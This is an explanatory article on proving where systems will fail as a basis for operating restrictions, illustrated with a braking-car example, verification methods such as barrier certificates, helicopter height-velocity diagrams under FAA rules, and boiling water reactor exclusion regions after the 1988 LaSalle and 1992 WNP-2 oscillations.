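# Proving Where a System Will Fail as a Basis for Deployment Restrictions

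## What it means to prove that a system will fail

A failure certificate is a proof that a system will violate a stated requirement in a known set of conditions. The system may be a machine, the software that controls a machine, or an AI model that answers questions. Most work on verifying such systems aims to prove the opposite, that nothing goes wrong anywhere in some range of conditions. People who know where a system will fail can place an operating restriction on it, which is a rule that forbids, limits or attaches conditions to its use in stated circumstances. Helicopter pilots and reactor operators have long worked under such restrictions, some based on proof and many on weaker evidence.

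The vocabulary comes from control engineering and software testing. A specification is the requirement that the system must meet. Pezzè and Young, in *Software Testing and Analysis*, ask that it be precise enough to rule out disagreement about whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. "Never come within 500 feet of another aircraft" is precise enough, unlike "fly safely". A failure region is a set of conditions in which the system breaks its specification, and a counterexample is a single input or run in which it does so. A counterexample is the simplest failure certificate. Stronger ones cover a whole region or establish a minimum violation rate, which is the share of a set of inputs on which the system breaks the specification. Establishing that minimum requires either a count of the unsafe inputs or a statistical bound from a sample. A safety certificate is checkable evidence that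 no violation occurs anywhere in a stated region.

For a system that acts over time, the state is a description of the system at one moment, such as its position and speed. The controller is whatever chooses the next action, whether a person or a program. Engineers analyse the controller and the physical system together, as a closed loop, because each keeps affecting the other. For example, braking changes the speed, which affects how the controller uses the brakes next.

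### A car that cannot stop in time

A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a straight road toward a stationary obstacle. The specification is that the car never touches the obstacle. The brakes can slow the car at up to 8 m/s². A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so this one needs 900/16 = 56.25 m at full braking. But its automatic controller was tuned for comfort and never brakes harder than 6 m/s², so it needs at least 900/12 = 75 m.

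When the obstacle is 80 m away, the car stops 5 m short of it. At 60 m the controller brakes as designed and the car still hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, although full braking would have stopped it with 3.75 m to spare. At 50 m the car would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even with full braking.

The collisions at 60 m and at 50 m call for different responses. Between 56.25 and 75 m the fault lies in the controller, and a programmer can fix it by letting the car brake harder. Below 56.25 m no change to the software helps, and the only remedy short of new brakes is a restriction that keeps the car out of those states. If fog cuts visibility to 50 m, the same formula, solved for speed, gives √(2 × 8 × 50), or 28.3 m/s, as the highest speed from which any controller could stop in time. The present controller can stop in time only from 24.5 m/s or less. A repairable fault may therefore also need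 a temporary restriction, which the operator can relax from 24.5 to 28.3 m/s once the better controller is in the car. A cautious operator would set the limit below the calculated one, say at 22 m/s instead of 24.5, leaving a margin between the computed failure boundary and the limit that operators must observe.

The calculation worked backward from the bad outcome to the states that lead to it, a procedure engineers call backward reachability. Repeating it for every speed gives the whole failure region. At 20 m/s, for instance, the installed controller fails at any gap below 33.3 m, and every controller fails below 25 m.

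### Four claims of different strength

Someone who reports that a system fails may mean any of four things:

1. One run fails. At 30 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, this car hits it.
2. Every state in a region fails under this controller. At 30 m/s, every gap under 75 m ends in a collision.
3. Every state in a region fails under any controller. At 30 m/s, that holds for every gap under 56.25 m.
4. Some member of a class of systems fails. Among all cars of this model, at least one cannot stop within 75 m, perhaps because its brakes are worn.

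If a system fails under every possible controller, it fails under the installed one, and if it fails from every state in a region, each of those states is a counterexample. The converses do not hold. A single crash at 60 m does not show whether the car would also have crashed at 61 m, so a restriction based on it needs a further argument about how far the failures extend. A proof that some car in a class will fail is weaker still as a basis for deciding about a particular car, since the faulty one may be a different car. It can support a rule for the whole class if nobody can tell the faulty cars from the sound ones before use.

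A proof that a system will fail under any controller must show that every permitted sequence of actions ends in failure. This is easily confused with showing that some permitted sequence does, which is nearly worthless as a basis for restrictions. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) defines two sets of states for vehicles steered by neural networks. The backprojection set contains the states from which the installed network drives the vehicle into a given target, such as an obstacle. The backreachable set contains the states from which some permitted action would take it there. Traced back over enough time, the backreachable set includes a car 500 m from the obstacle, because a driver could keep going, so being in that set is not a reason to restrict driving.

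*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea through its complement, the maximal safe set. This is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe. From any state outside it, no choice does. The paper's example is a small vehicle on a race track that must stay between the track boundaries and can change its speed by at most 1 m/s each second. When the surroundings also vary, because of wind or another driver, the problem becomes a game. In *Analysis of dynamical systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2023), the controller wins if it can keep the system out of the bad states, and the disturbance wins if it can force the system into them. A restriction for states in which the disturbance wins is therefore based on the worst wind or driver that the model allows, which may be rare.

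### Safe, failing or undecided

Analysing a system against a specification can produce a proof of safety, a proof of failure, or neither. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an annual contest for software that checks neural networks scores all three outcomes. Each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit. It earns 10 points for correctly reporting either that the specification holds or that the network violates it, earns nothing for answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers then run through the network themselves. This is reasonable because one run is enough to check a counterexample, while a claim of safety usually covers infinitely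 many inputs.

If a search finds no safety proof, the result is "undecided". The system may be unsafe, but it is equally possible that the computer ran out of time or that a proof exists in a form nobody searched for. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the certificates that engineers commonly use for nonlinear systems: failing to find a valid certificate does not show whether the system is safe. A regulator may still refuse permission because there is no safety proof, and many do. But that refusal is based on ignorance, and a better analysis could remove the reason for it without any change to the system. A restriction based on a failure certificate stays justified until somebody changes the system, the specification or the model behind the proof.

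Better tools will shrink the undecided category but cannot eliminate it. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every system controlled by a neural network, whether it ever reaches a bad state. Their proof uses a neural network to simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose memory is two whole numbers. One pass through a small network with three inputs and three outputs carries out one step of the machine, and feeding the output back in as the next input runs the whole program. An algorithm that could always determine whether the network reaches a given state could also determine whether any such program halts, which is known to be impossible.

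This difficulty affects proofs of safety more than proofs of failure. From a single starting state, an analyst can run the system forward and compare each new state with the bad ones. If the system ever fails, this search finds the failure after finitely many steps. If the system is safe, the search never ends, and the analyst never learns from it that the system is safe. The theorem implies that every checking program fails on some network in the class, but not that any particular network is unsafe or even hard to check.

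### Approximating from the inside and from the outside

Outside textbook examples, nobody can compute the failure region exactly. Goubault and Putot (2019) note in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* that the reachable states of a nonlinear system generally cannot be computed exactly, so analysts compute a simpler set instead. This set can be an under-approximation, which lies wholly inside the true set, or an over-approximation, which contains the true set and possibly more.

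A proof of safety needs an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some it can't. If this set contains no bad state, the system can't reach one. But a bad state in the set may be one the system never reaches, so a proof of failure needs an under-approximation instead. *Safety Model Checking with Complementary Approximations* (2016) describes a method that maintains a sequence of each kind. It over-approximates the states the system can reach from its starting point to prove safety, and under-approximates the states that lead to a violation to prove failure.

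The car example shows how the two can be confused. Suppose the engineers know only that the braking limit lies between 7 and 9 m/s². At 9 m/s² the car needs 50 m to stop, so a collision is certain at every gap below 50 m, and those gaps form an under-approximation of the failure region. At 7 m/s² it needs 64.3 m, so a controller that always brakes fully is certain to avoid every obstacle beyond that distance. The gaps from 50 to 64.3 m are undecided. An operator who forbids every gap under 64.3 m has a failure certificate only for those below 50 m, and forbidding the rest is a sensible precaution.

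Rober and colleagues give a case in which an over-approximation raises a false alarm. A robot approaches an obstacle and passes above or below it, depending on where it starts. An analysis that encloses all the robot's possible future positions in one convex shape (one without dents or holes) has to cover both paths and everything between them, including the obstacle, even though no path touches it. Working backward from the obstacle removes the alarm, because none of the robot's starting positions lies in the set of states that could lead to it. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) also over-approximates the failure region. It computes a set of starting states that certainly meet the specification, subtracts that set from all the starting states, and describes the rest as states that "potentially" lead to a violation. Some of these may be safe, so a restriction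 based on them may forbid harmless use.

### Certificates for safety and matching certificates for failure

Barrier certificates are a popular way to prove a system safe without computing the set of states it can reach. Each is a function that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) sets out the method and a matching kind of proof that a system will reach an unsafe state, which Stephen Prajna developed with the control theorist Anders Rantzer.

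Prajna introduces the two kinds of proof with a small network of thirteen states and fourteen one-way transitions. States 1 to 3 are possible starting points and states 11 to 13 are bad. A proof of safety assigns a number to every state so that the number never rises along a transition and is higher at every bad state than at every start. No route can then lead from a start to a bad state, because the number would have to rise somewhere along it. A proof of failure is a flow of one unit that enters at the starts and exits at the bad states, with as much leaving each state on the way as enters it. In Prajna's network, such a flow exists along the route 2, 5, 6, 10, 13. If the transition from 2 to 5 ran the other way, there would be no such flow, and a numbering that proves safety would exist instead. The duality theorem of linear programming, a branch of optimisation, guarantees that exactly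 one of the two proofs exists for any finite network.

For a system that moves continuously, a barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or less at every starting state.
- B is greater than zero at every bad state.
- B never increases as the system moves.

For the car and its installed controller, one such function is B = v²/12 − d, where v is the speed and d is the gap to the obstacle. B is the stopping distance minus the distance available. During braking at 6 m/s², both distances shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A car that starts 80 m away at 30 m/s has B = 75 − 80 = −5. A car that touches the obstacle while still moving has d = 0 and therefore a positive B, so the first car can never hit the obstacle while moving.

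A failure certificate in the same style uses a function that strictly decreases as long as the system stays outside the bad region, starts at zero or less, and is positive along every other way out of the area under study. The function has a lowest value, so it cannot keep falling for ever, and the system cannot stay outside the bad region for ever. The system also cannot leave by another exit, because the function would have to be positive there. It must therefore enter the bad region. Prajna also gives a version with a density function, which is spread over the states like a fluid and carried along by the system's motion. This version covers all starting states of the chosen kind except possibly a set of zero volume. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) adds a deadline for systems that move in discrete steps. If the function must fall by more than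 a fixed amount at every step, every run enters the target within a known number of steps. The paper is about desirable targets, but the mathematics is the same for a target that people want to avoid.

These conditions also differ in how strong a claim they prove. Prajna uses "reachability" to mean that at least one trajectory reaches the target, so proving it yields a counterexample. Proving "eventuality", his term for every trajectory from the starting set reaching the target, yields a failure region. He also shows how to prove that the system reaches the target under every possible disturbance, by requiring the function to decrease whatever the disturbance does. Replacing the disturbance with the controller's choices gives a proof that no controller can keep the system out of the target.

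For the car, a slightly different function makes that proof short. Let W = v²/16 − d, the shortest possible stopping distance minus the distance to the obstacle. Full braking keeps W constant, and anything gentler increases it, so no controller can reduce it. With the obstacle 50 m away, W starts at 56.25 − 50 = 6.25. A car at rest in front of the obstacle would have a W of zero or less, so this car cannot stop in time. While the obstacle is still ahead, v² is at least 16 × 6.25 = 100, so the car travels at 10 m/s or more and hits the obstacle within five seconds.

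In a finite network exactly one of the paired certificates exists, but in the continuous case at most one can exist, and a search may find neither. Prajna gives the example of a system with two state variables that starts in a strip along the top edge of a square, and asks which of the other three edges it can reach. One search finds a barrier certificate proving that the system cannot reach the bottom edge. For the right-hand edge, a search over the whole strip finds neither certificate, so he cuts the strip in half, finds neither for either half, and cuts the left half again. He then finds that the system cannot reach the right-hand edge from the outer quarter but can reach it from at least one point in the inner quarter. The right half of the strip is still undecided when the procedure stops. Each search used polynomials of degree eight and took under four seconds on a computer of the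 time.

A failed search for a barrier certificate does not prove that a system is unsafe, even where theory guarantees that every safe system has one. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves that a certificate exists for every robustly safe system that obeys an ordinary differential equation. For systems that move in discrete steps, *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) states that a barrier certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. But a computer searches only a limited family of functions, such as polynomials up to some degree, and *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) warns against inferring failure from a fruitless search for that reason. *Closure Certificates* (2023) shows that for any degree, there is a safe system with no barrier certificate of that degree, although a very simple function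 of pairs of states proves it safe. To get from "no certificate found" to "unsafe", an analyst would have to rule out every possible function, and the practical way to do that is to find the matching failure certificate.

### The model and the specification

Every proof of this kind is about a mathematical model and first assumes that the model matches the real system. Samari and colleagues observe that accurate models are often unavailable, that the models in use tend to be simplified, and that it is hard to quantify how much a model built from data differs from the true system.

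The direction of a modelling error determines whether it threatens the failure proof or the safety proof. If the model leaves out a half-second delay in the real brakes, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 15 m more to stop than the model predicts. The proof that it cannot avoid an obstacle at 50 m still holds, because the real car is worse than the modelled one. The proof that the installed controller is safe at 80 m no longer holds, because the car now needs 90 m. If the real car instead brakes better than the model allows, or can steer around an obstacle that the model places on a straight road without considering steering, the safety proof still holds but the failure proof may be false. A failure certificate should therefore credit the system with every ability it might plausibly have, whereas a safety case should assume the worst. In a failure proof, "any controller" means any controller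 that uses the actions in the model.

Even when the system is a neural network, which is itself a mathematical object, a proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier contests for verification tools accepted counterexamples that met the specification's constraints only to within a small tolerance. Relaxing the constraints in this way can allow a counterexample when the original problem has none. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output satisfies them only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against a rival tool that proved the network safe.

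The second premise, which no proof can establish, is that the specification captures what people care about. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on safety-critical software, states that the notion of what software is intended to do is informal and must partly remain so. Even a specification as simple as the car's, that it never touches the obstacle, can miss what people care about because it treats all contact alike. A car travelling at 30 m/s hits the obstacle at 2 m/s if it brakes fully from 56 m away, and at 27 m/s if it does so from 10 m away. If the concern is injury, and impacts below 5 m/s do no harm, the unavoidable failure region ends at 54.7 m instead of 56.25 m. If the obstacle is an empty plastic bag, the car may need no restriction.

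## Helicopters: heights and speeds from which no safe landing is possible

If a helicopter's engine fails at certain heights and speeds, nothing the pilot does will produce a safe landing, just as a driver who is already too close to an obstacle cannot avoid hitting it. Manufacturers shade these combinations on a chart of height against airspeed, called the height-velocity diagram or, among pilots, the dead man's curve. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, requires manufacturers to draw the chart, but it forbids only some helicopters from flying in the shaded area.

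### Landing without an engine

A helicopter with a dead engine can land by autorotation, a descent in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. The FAA's *Helicopter Emergencies and Hazards*, a chapter of a handbook for pilots, describes the procedure. When the engine stops, a freewheeling unit disconnects it from the rotor. The pilot must immediately lower the collective, the lever that sets the angle of all the blades together. This reduces lift and drag, and the helicopter starts to descend. Near the ground the pilot raises the nose in a flare, which slows both the forward motion and the descent. In the last few feet the pilot raises the collective, using the energy stored in the spinning blades to cushion the touchdown.

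The pilot has only that stored energy to cushion the landing, so the descent must already be fairly slow. A helicopter in autorotation sinks fast at zero airspeed and most slowly at about 50 to 60 knots. A pilot who loses the engine in a high hover must therefore give up height to gain speed. Reaching 60 knots (31 m/s) from a standstill takes at least v²/2g, or about 49 m (160 feet), even without drag, and the flare needs more height after that.

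*Understanding 'The Dead Man's Curve'* (Kumar, 2021) explains that after an engine failure, the rotor slows faster if it was absorbing more torque when the engine failed, and more gradually if it has more inertia. Hovering takes a lot of power, so the rotor loses speed quickly if the pilot is slow to lower the collective in a hover. Some designers add weights to the blade tips to increase inertia and give the pilot more time to react.

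If the engine fails in a hover at two or three feet, the rotor holds enough energy to cushion the drop, and pilots practise this routinely. At 100 feet, the rotor does not hold enough energy, and the helicopter is too low to build up speed for a flare. *Enter At Own Risk*, by the helicopter pilot Engelsman (1990), discusses a sample diagram in which a hover becomes safe again only above 450 feet. The unsafe band of heights narrows as airspeed increases and closes at a point called the knee. Most diagrams also shade a second area, at low height and high speed, where the helicopter would hit the ground too fast.

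### Finding the boundary

According to Kumar, manufacturers calculate the boundary with a mathematical model and then check the model in flight. The flight tests cover engine failures, engine-off landings and "lever delay", the time a pilot takes to recognise the failure and start lowering the collective.

Engelsman, whose article the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted from an Australian government safety digest, describes the flight tests. Manufacturers leave them until the end of the certification programme and use their oldest development aircraft, because an unsafe landing by definition damages the helicopter. The test pilot first learns how the helicopter behaves in autorotation, including how fast its rotor slows and at what height to flare. Engineers load it to the required weight and fit instruments to record accelerations, and fire and rescue crews stand by. The pilot then flies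 dozens or even hundreds of test points, working up to the limits of what the helicopter can withstand. Sometimes a landing exceeds those limits, and the programme stops until the manufacturer has repaired or replaced the helicopter. Finally, an experienced test pilot spot-checks points along the boundary for the certification authority.

A good test landing shows that a safe landing from that height and speed is possible. A landing that breaks the helicopter shows only that one pilot's handling failed, and no test programme can try every height, speed and sequence of control movements to establish that every pilot would fail throughout the shaded area. Engineers also cannot assume that a result at one height holds at all greater or all lower heights, because a hover may be safe at 3 feet and at 500 feet but not in between. They use the model and interpolation to fill in the boundary. Well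 inside it, the energy argument is the strongest evidence that no pilot could land safely, since no handling of the controls can supply height or speed that the helicopter lacks.

Some flight manuals use a weaker definition. Kumar quotes the manual of the AW139, a twin-engine helicopter, which defines the region as one from which a safe landing "cannot be assured". A region defined this way may be an over-approximation that includes some survivable points. But manufacturers want the region to be as small as possible, so they have little reason to exaggerate it.

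Their interest in a small area also leaves pilots without a margin. Engelsman warns that the diagram, unlike other performance data in the manual, has no allowance for error and reflects the ability of someone who is probably the best pilot in that machine. Instructors who simulated engine failures just outside the line have had accidents. Kumar, however, writes that the diagram assumes average experience and skill. Under the regulations, the landings and take-offs that a manufacturer must demonstrate cannot depend on exceptional piloting skill, but the rule on the diagram itself specifies neither a level of skill nor a margin. By comparison, *Subpart G—Operating Limitations and Information* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, caps the never-exceed speed at 90% of the maximum speeds established in design and testing. Given the accidents Engelsman mentions,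 an ordinary pilot would be wise to assume that the true failure region extends somewhat beyond the printed line.

### The rule that requires a diagram

Part 27 of the aviation regulations covers smaller, "normal category" helicopters, and Part 29 covers transport helicopters. Section 27.87, as it stands in the eCFR, requires the manufacturer to establish a limiting envelope if there is any combination of height and forward speed, including a hover, "under which a safe landing cannot be made" after a specified loss of power. The manufacturer must do this for a range of weights and for altitudes up to 7,000 feet, or up to the helicopter's ceiling if that is lower.

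The loss of power assumed for the envelope depends on the helicopter's design. A single-engine helicopter is assumed to lose all power, so the pilot must autorotate. A multi-engine helicopter whose engines are isolated, so that one failure leaves the others running, is assumed to lose one engine, and the manufacturer may count only the minimum specified power from the others. The eCFR's *§ 29.87 Height-velocity envelope* applies the same test to transport helicopters. If a transport helicopter has only one engine, or several that do not meet the isolation standard, the manufacturer must work out the envelope for complete power failure.

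The legal requirement applies if there is even one combination of height and speed from which the helicopter cannot land safely after an engine failure, however rarely engines fail and however seldom pilots fly at that combination. Limits on ship shafts and road bridges, by contrast, depend on a calculated number. The helicopter requirement is correspondingly mild, in that the manufacturer must find and describe the failure region but can still have the helicopter certified. Kumar reports that almost every helicopter flight manual contains the diagram, so a rule that refused certification to any helicopter with a failure region would exclude nearly all of them.

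The FAA last amended 29.87 in 1996 and 27.87 in 2023, and the 2023 amendment did not change the duty. *Normal and Transport Category Rotorcraft Certification* (2023), which took effect on 11 April that year, lists the FAA's changes to 27.87 and 29.1517 among "typographical or standardizing corrections" that add no cost. The version of the rule that Engelsman quoted in 1990 uses "forward speed" and "height-speed envelope" where the current text uses "velocity", but the same condition triggers it.

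### A limitation or a warning

Whether a pilot must stay out of the shaded area depends largely on where the diagram appears in the flight manual. The eCFR's *§ 91.9 Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* prohibits operating a civil aircraft without complying with the operating limitations in its approved manual. Pilots have no such general duty to comply with the manual's performance information, which describes what the aircraft can do.

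For normal category helicopters, Part 27 lists the diagram as performance information, not as an operating limitation. For transport helicopters certified in Category A, which must meet the engine isolation standard, it is a limitation. *§ 29.1517* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to establish the combinations of height and speed from which a safe landing is impossible after a power failure. *§ 29.1583 Operating limitations* requires the manual to give this information as a limitation.

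The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists the envelope of a Category B transport helicopter as performance information, unless the helicopter already has it as an operating limitation. The Code of Federal Regulations' general provisions for transport helicopters allow a helicopter of 20,000 pounds or less with ten or more passenger seats to be certified in Category B only if it also meets 29.87 and 29.1517. Adding a tenth seat can therefore make the envelope an operating limitation, although it doesn't change how the helicopter falls.

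Engelsman argued in 1990 that the diagram is only advisory. He acknowledged that some manuals print it in the limitations section, but considered this "not strictly correct" because the diagram does not prohibit anything. This is a fair account of the rules for small helicopters, but as a general statement it was already too broad for the United States, where the Category A provisions date from the 1980s or earlier. Engelsman's first rule for pilots was still to stay out of the shaded area if at all possible.

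Even an advisory diagram can be part of the evidence for suspending a pilot's licence. The NTSB's *Opinion and Order* (2012), a decision of the National Transportation Safety Board on a pilot's appeal, concerned a helicopter that followed a tour boat down a rocky river in Oregon to film a commercial. An FAA inspector interviewed five witnesses, estimated the helicopter's height and speed from each account and plotted the results on the helicopter's height-speed diagram. All five points fell well inside the shaded area. The FAA charged the pilot with flying too low to make an emergency landing without undue hazard to people or property below, which a rule for all aircraft forbids, rather than with entering the shaded area. The diagram was evidence of that hazard, along with the terrain and the boats nearby, and the board upheld a 120-day suspension.

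The pilot and one of his experts argued that the diagram applied only at take-off, but his other expert disagreed. The board also distinguished an earlier case in which it had found no violation. The helicopter in that case had emergency floats that could deploy in as little as 1.5 to 3 seconds, so its pilot could have landed safely on the water.

### Why pilots enter the region

Some jobs require a helicopter to hover in the shaded area, such as hoisting people, carrying loads on slings, repairing power lines and lowering sonar into the sea. Kumar reports that the Indian Navy's Sea Kings hover at 50 feet to use their sonar and that the Russian Ka-28 hovers at about 75 feet. In his account, crews can still do such work and use the diagram to see their exposure and keep it short. Engelsman advises pilots who must enter the area to prepare for a crash, with a sound seat, a tight harness and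 perhaps a helmet.

Every take-off starts at zero height and zero speed, and Part 27 requires a procedure that lets the pilot land safely if an engine fails at any point. This usually means gaining speed close to the ground before climbing past the knee. Where buildings or trees block that path, the pilot may have to climb steeply through the shaded area.

Even binding rules allow some flight at these heights and speeds. Section 91.9 lets a transport helicopter pass briefly through the "prohibited range" when it takes off from or lands at a heliport built over water, if it has flotation gear and could ditch safely there. A US rule for air tours confines some powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically but cruise on wings, to heights and speeds that would permit a safe landing after a loss of power. The rule's text in the eCFR exempts take-off, landing and the transition to and from a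 hover. According to Kumar, a Category A helicopter faces no height-velocity restriction if it keeps to its approved weights and take-off and landing profiles.

These exceptions are reasonable because the diagram proves only that a helicopter hovering at 100 feet cannot land safely if its engine fails, whereas the car 50 m from its obstacle is certain to crash. The helicopter's risk depends on how often engines fail and how long it stays in the region, neither of which the diagram shows. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine fails once in 100,000 flying hours. The chance of a failure during a five-minute hoist is then about 1 in 1.2 million. For a power-line pilot who spends 500 hours a year in the shaded area, it is about 1 in 200 each year. The failure region is the same in both cases, but the power-line operator has a much stronger reason to change the job or buy a different helicopter.

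The diagram also covers only the failure that the manufacturer analysed, which for a twin-engine helicopter is usually the loss of one engine. Losing both is very rare, but contaminated fuel can cause it, and test pilots seldom test it in medium or heavy twins because it is dangerous. Engelsman points out that wind matters too, because a helicopter hovering into a 40-knot wind has 40 knots of airspeed but no speed over the ground, so the pilot cannot flare without touching down backwards.

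Neither the model nor the flight tests behind the diagram account for a tail rotor failure, which may make the helicopter swing round violently within seconds. Adam Lowes, a flight test instructor whom Kumar interviewed, explains that the tests allow the helicopter to land with some forward speed, which is possible only if the pilot can still steer. A helicopter flying at a height and speed outside the shaded area may therefore still be unable to land safely if its tail rotor fails.

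## Boiling water reactors: regions of power and flow closed to operators

Operators of boiling water reactors use a chart, much like the helicopter pilot's, that plots a reactor's power against the flow of water through its core. In the corner where power is high and flow is low, the power can start to swing up and down without anyone touching the controls. At first, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, exempted a plant from special limits in that corner if a calculation showed its core was stable. In 1988 a core with a comfortable calculated margin oscillated there, and the NRC had almost every plant close the corner. Four years later another reactor oscillated just outside the closed area.

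### How boiling makes the power swing

Water enters the bottom of the core and boils as it rises past the fuel. Liquid water slows the neutrons that fission releases, and slow neutrons split more uranium, so power rises when the core holds more liquid and falls when it holds more steam. This normally steadies the reactor, because a rise in power makes more steam, which brings the power back down. But steam takes time to travel up through the core, so the correction comes late.

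If the flow into the core dips briefly, the slower water boils more, and the extra steam moves upward in a density wave. The steam lowers the power. It also resists the flow, most strongly near the top of the core, where there is already the most steam. At lower power, less steam forms, the resistance drops, and more cold water flows in at the bottom. The power then climbs and makes more steam, and the cycle repeats every two or three seconds. High power and low flow strengthen the oscillation, according to an NRC training text, the *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*. So does producing most of the power near the bottom of the core, because the steam then forms lower down and takes longer to leave.

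The decay ratio measures whether such an oscillation dies away. It is the size of one peak divided by the size of the previous peak, both measured from the average power. At a decay ratio of 0.6, nine swings reduce an oscillation to 0.6⁹, or about 1% of its original size, which takes about 23 seconds if each swing lasts 2.5 seconds. At 0.8, the same reduction takes 21 swings, or about 52 seconds. At 1.0 the oscillation never dies away, and above 1.0 it grows until other effects in the core hold it at a steady size, which may be very large.

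The specification is a US design rule, General Design Criterion 12. It requires that power oscillations that could push the fuel past its limits either cannot occur or can be detected and suppressed reliably and readily.

### A predicted decay ratio of 0.60

The first boiling water reactors were designed to have decay ratios below 0.5, but later cores had higher power densities and decay ratios closer to 1.0. In 1984, after instability had twice shut down the Italian plant Caorso, the reactors' designer, General Electric (GE), advised operators to insert control rods immediately if the recirculation pumps, which force water through the core, stopped, and to continue until the reactor was at or below the 80% rod line. A rod line is the path a reactor follows on the power-flow map when the flow changes and the control rods do not move. Its percentage is roughly the power the reactor would reach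 at full flow.

The NRC made this advice conditional on a plant's calculated decay ratio. It found that GE's method of calculating the ratio was uncertain by 20%, and that of Exxon, another fuel supplier, by 25%. The NRC's letter *Technical Resolution of Generic Issue B-19* (1986) explains that a core with a ratio of 0.80 by GE's method might therefore be on the verge of sustained oscillation. Only plants unable to show a lower ratio needed operating limits consistent with GE's advice. The letter reports that many owners had already written these limits into their rules, although the NRC later described the advice in training slides as "largely ignored".

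LaSalle Unit 2, in Illinois, had a predicted decay ratio of 0.60. On 9 March 1988 it was running at 84% of rated power and 76% of rated flow when a technician testing a water-level instrument opened the wrong valve. The resulting false reading stopped both recirculation pumps. Flow fell to what natural circulation could supply, and power fell to about 40%. The sudden drop also disrupted the heaters that warm the incoming water, and the colder water raised the power again.

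According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988), about five minutes after the pumps stopped, operators saw the power swinging between 25% and 50% every two or three seconds. They tried to restart a pump but failed. At about seven minutes, as they prepared to shut the reactor down by hand, the power reached 118% and triggered an automatic scram, the rapid insertion of all the control rods. A high-speed recorder showed that the swings had by then grown to at least 100% of rated power from trough to peak, but the fuel stayed within its limits.

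The 0.80 threshold allowed for an error of 0.20 in the calculated ratio, but the prediction for LaSalle was off by at least 0.40. When GE repeated the analysis with data recorded during the event, the result depended heavily on the power distribution, the water temperature and other inputs. Some of the error therefore came from calculating the ratio for conditions that differed from the actual ones. But the plant's owner thought the actual conditions were only slightly more severe than the assumed ones. Forrest Remick, who chaired the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, later wrote that the committee was disappointed by "the inadequacy of existing analytical tools".

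The plant had relied on the mistaken analysis to leave GE's advice out of its procedures. The NRC's *AEOD Concerns Regarding the Power Oscillation Event at LaSalle 2 (BWR-5)* (1988), by the agency's office for analysing operating experience, describes the advice as "knowingly not in place". The 1986 letter permitted this omission. Nobody had trained the operators for an oscillation that the analysis ruled out, and they let the reactor oscillate for nearly two minutes before deciding to shut it down. If they had managed to restart a pump, it would have driven cold water into an unstable core and raised the power further.

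The calculation could not guarantee safety, since it covered only the conditions fed into it and came from a method with a known error. It had replaced the precaution of inserting some control rods after a pump failure, which loses a plant only some electricity. An uncertain calculation was a poor reason to give up that precaution, and the NRC stopped accepting it. Under the NRC's *Bulletin 88-07*, issued in June 1988, every boiling water reactor was to have procedures and training for oscillations "regardless of calculated decay ratios".

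The NRC's analysts had reason to apply what they learned from LaSalle to all other plants. Those plants relied on similar calculations, and LaSalle's core had been calculated to be more stable than the typical core, so other reactors might be more likely to oscillate.

### Three closed regions

In December 1988 the NRC's *Bulletin 88-07, Supplement 1* gave operators 30 days to adopt three exclusion regions that GE had drawn on the power-flow map. Operators could not deliberately enter Region A, above the 100% rod line at less than 40% flow, or the neighbouring Region B. If they strayed into either, they had to leave at once, in some plants by scramming the reactor. They could enter Region C mainly to withdraw control rods during start-up. The lower boundary of the excluded area ran along the 80% rod line.

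Operators at many plants also had to scram the reactor by hand whenever both pumps stopped, because the automatic protection responded to the average power of the core. In some oscillations, power rises in one half of the core while it falls in the other, so the average barely changes. In tests at Caorso, local detectors registered power swings of 60% while the average swung by only 12%.

GE based these regions on operating experience and tests with its own fuel, and expected instability inside them only with varying probability, so they were not failure regions in the strict sense. The NRC's analysts found 167 US events since 1980 in which one or two recirculation pumps had stopped in a running reactor, and LaSalle was the only US case of growing oscillations in their database. Plants also passed through the unstable corner during ordinary start-ups and shutdowns. Many of these entries must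 have ended without growing oscillations, although plants did not have to report small ones. The restriction was still reasonable, because the design rule requires oscillations to be impossible or reliably suppressed, and LaSalle had shown that they were neither. Operators also lose little when the closed area is larger than the true failure region, provided that everything outside it is safe.

### An oscillation outside the boundary

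On 15 August 1992, Washington Nuclear Power Unit 2 was returning to full power after a repair. The operators had reached about 36% power and were closing a valve to switch one of the recirculation pumps to high speed. The reactor moved down the 76% rod line to about 34% power and 27% flow, about 4% of rated power below the excluded region. Its power began to oscillate there with a period of two seconds. According to the NRC's *Information Notice 92-74* (1992), the swings grew to about 25% of rated power from trough to peak, and the operators scrammed the reactor by hand. The oscillations did not damage the fuel.

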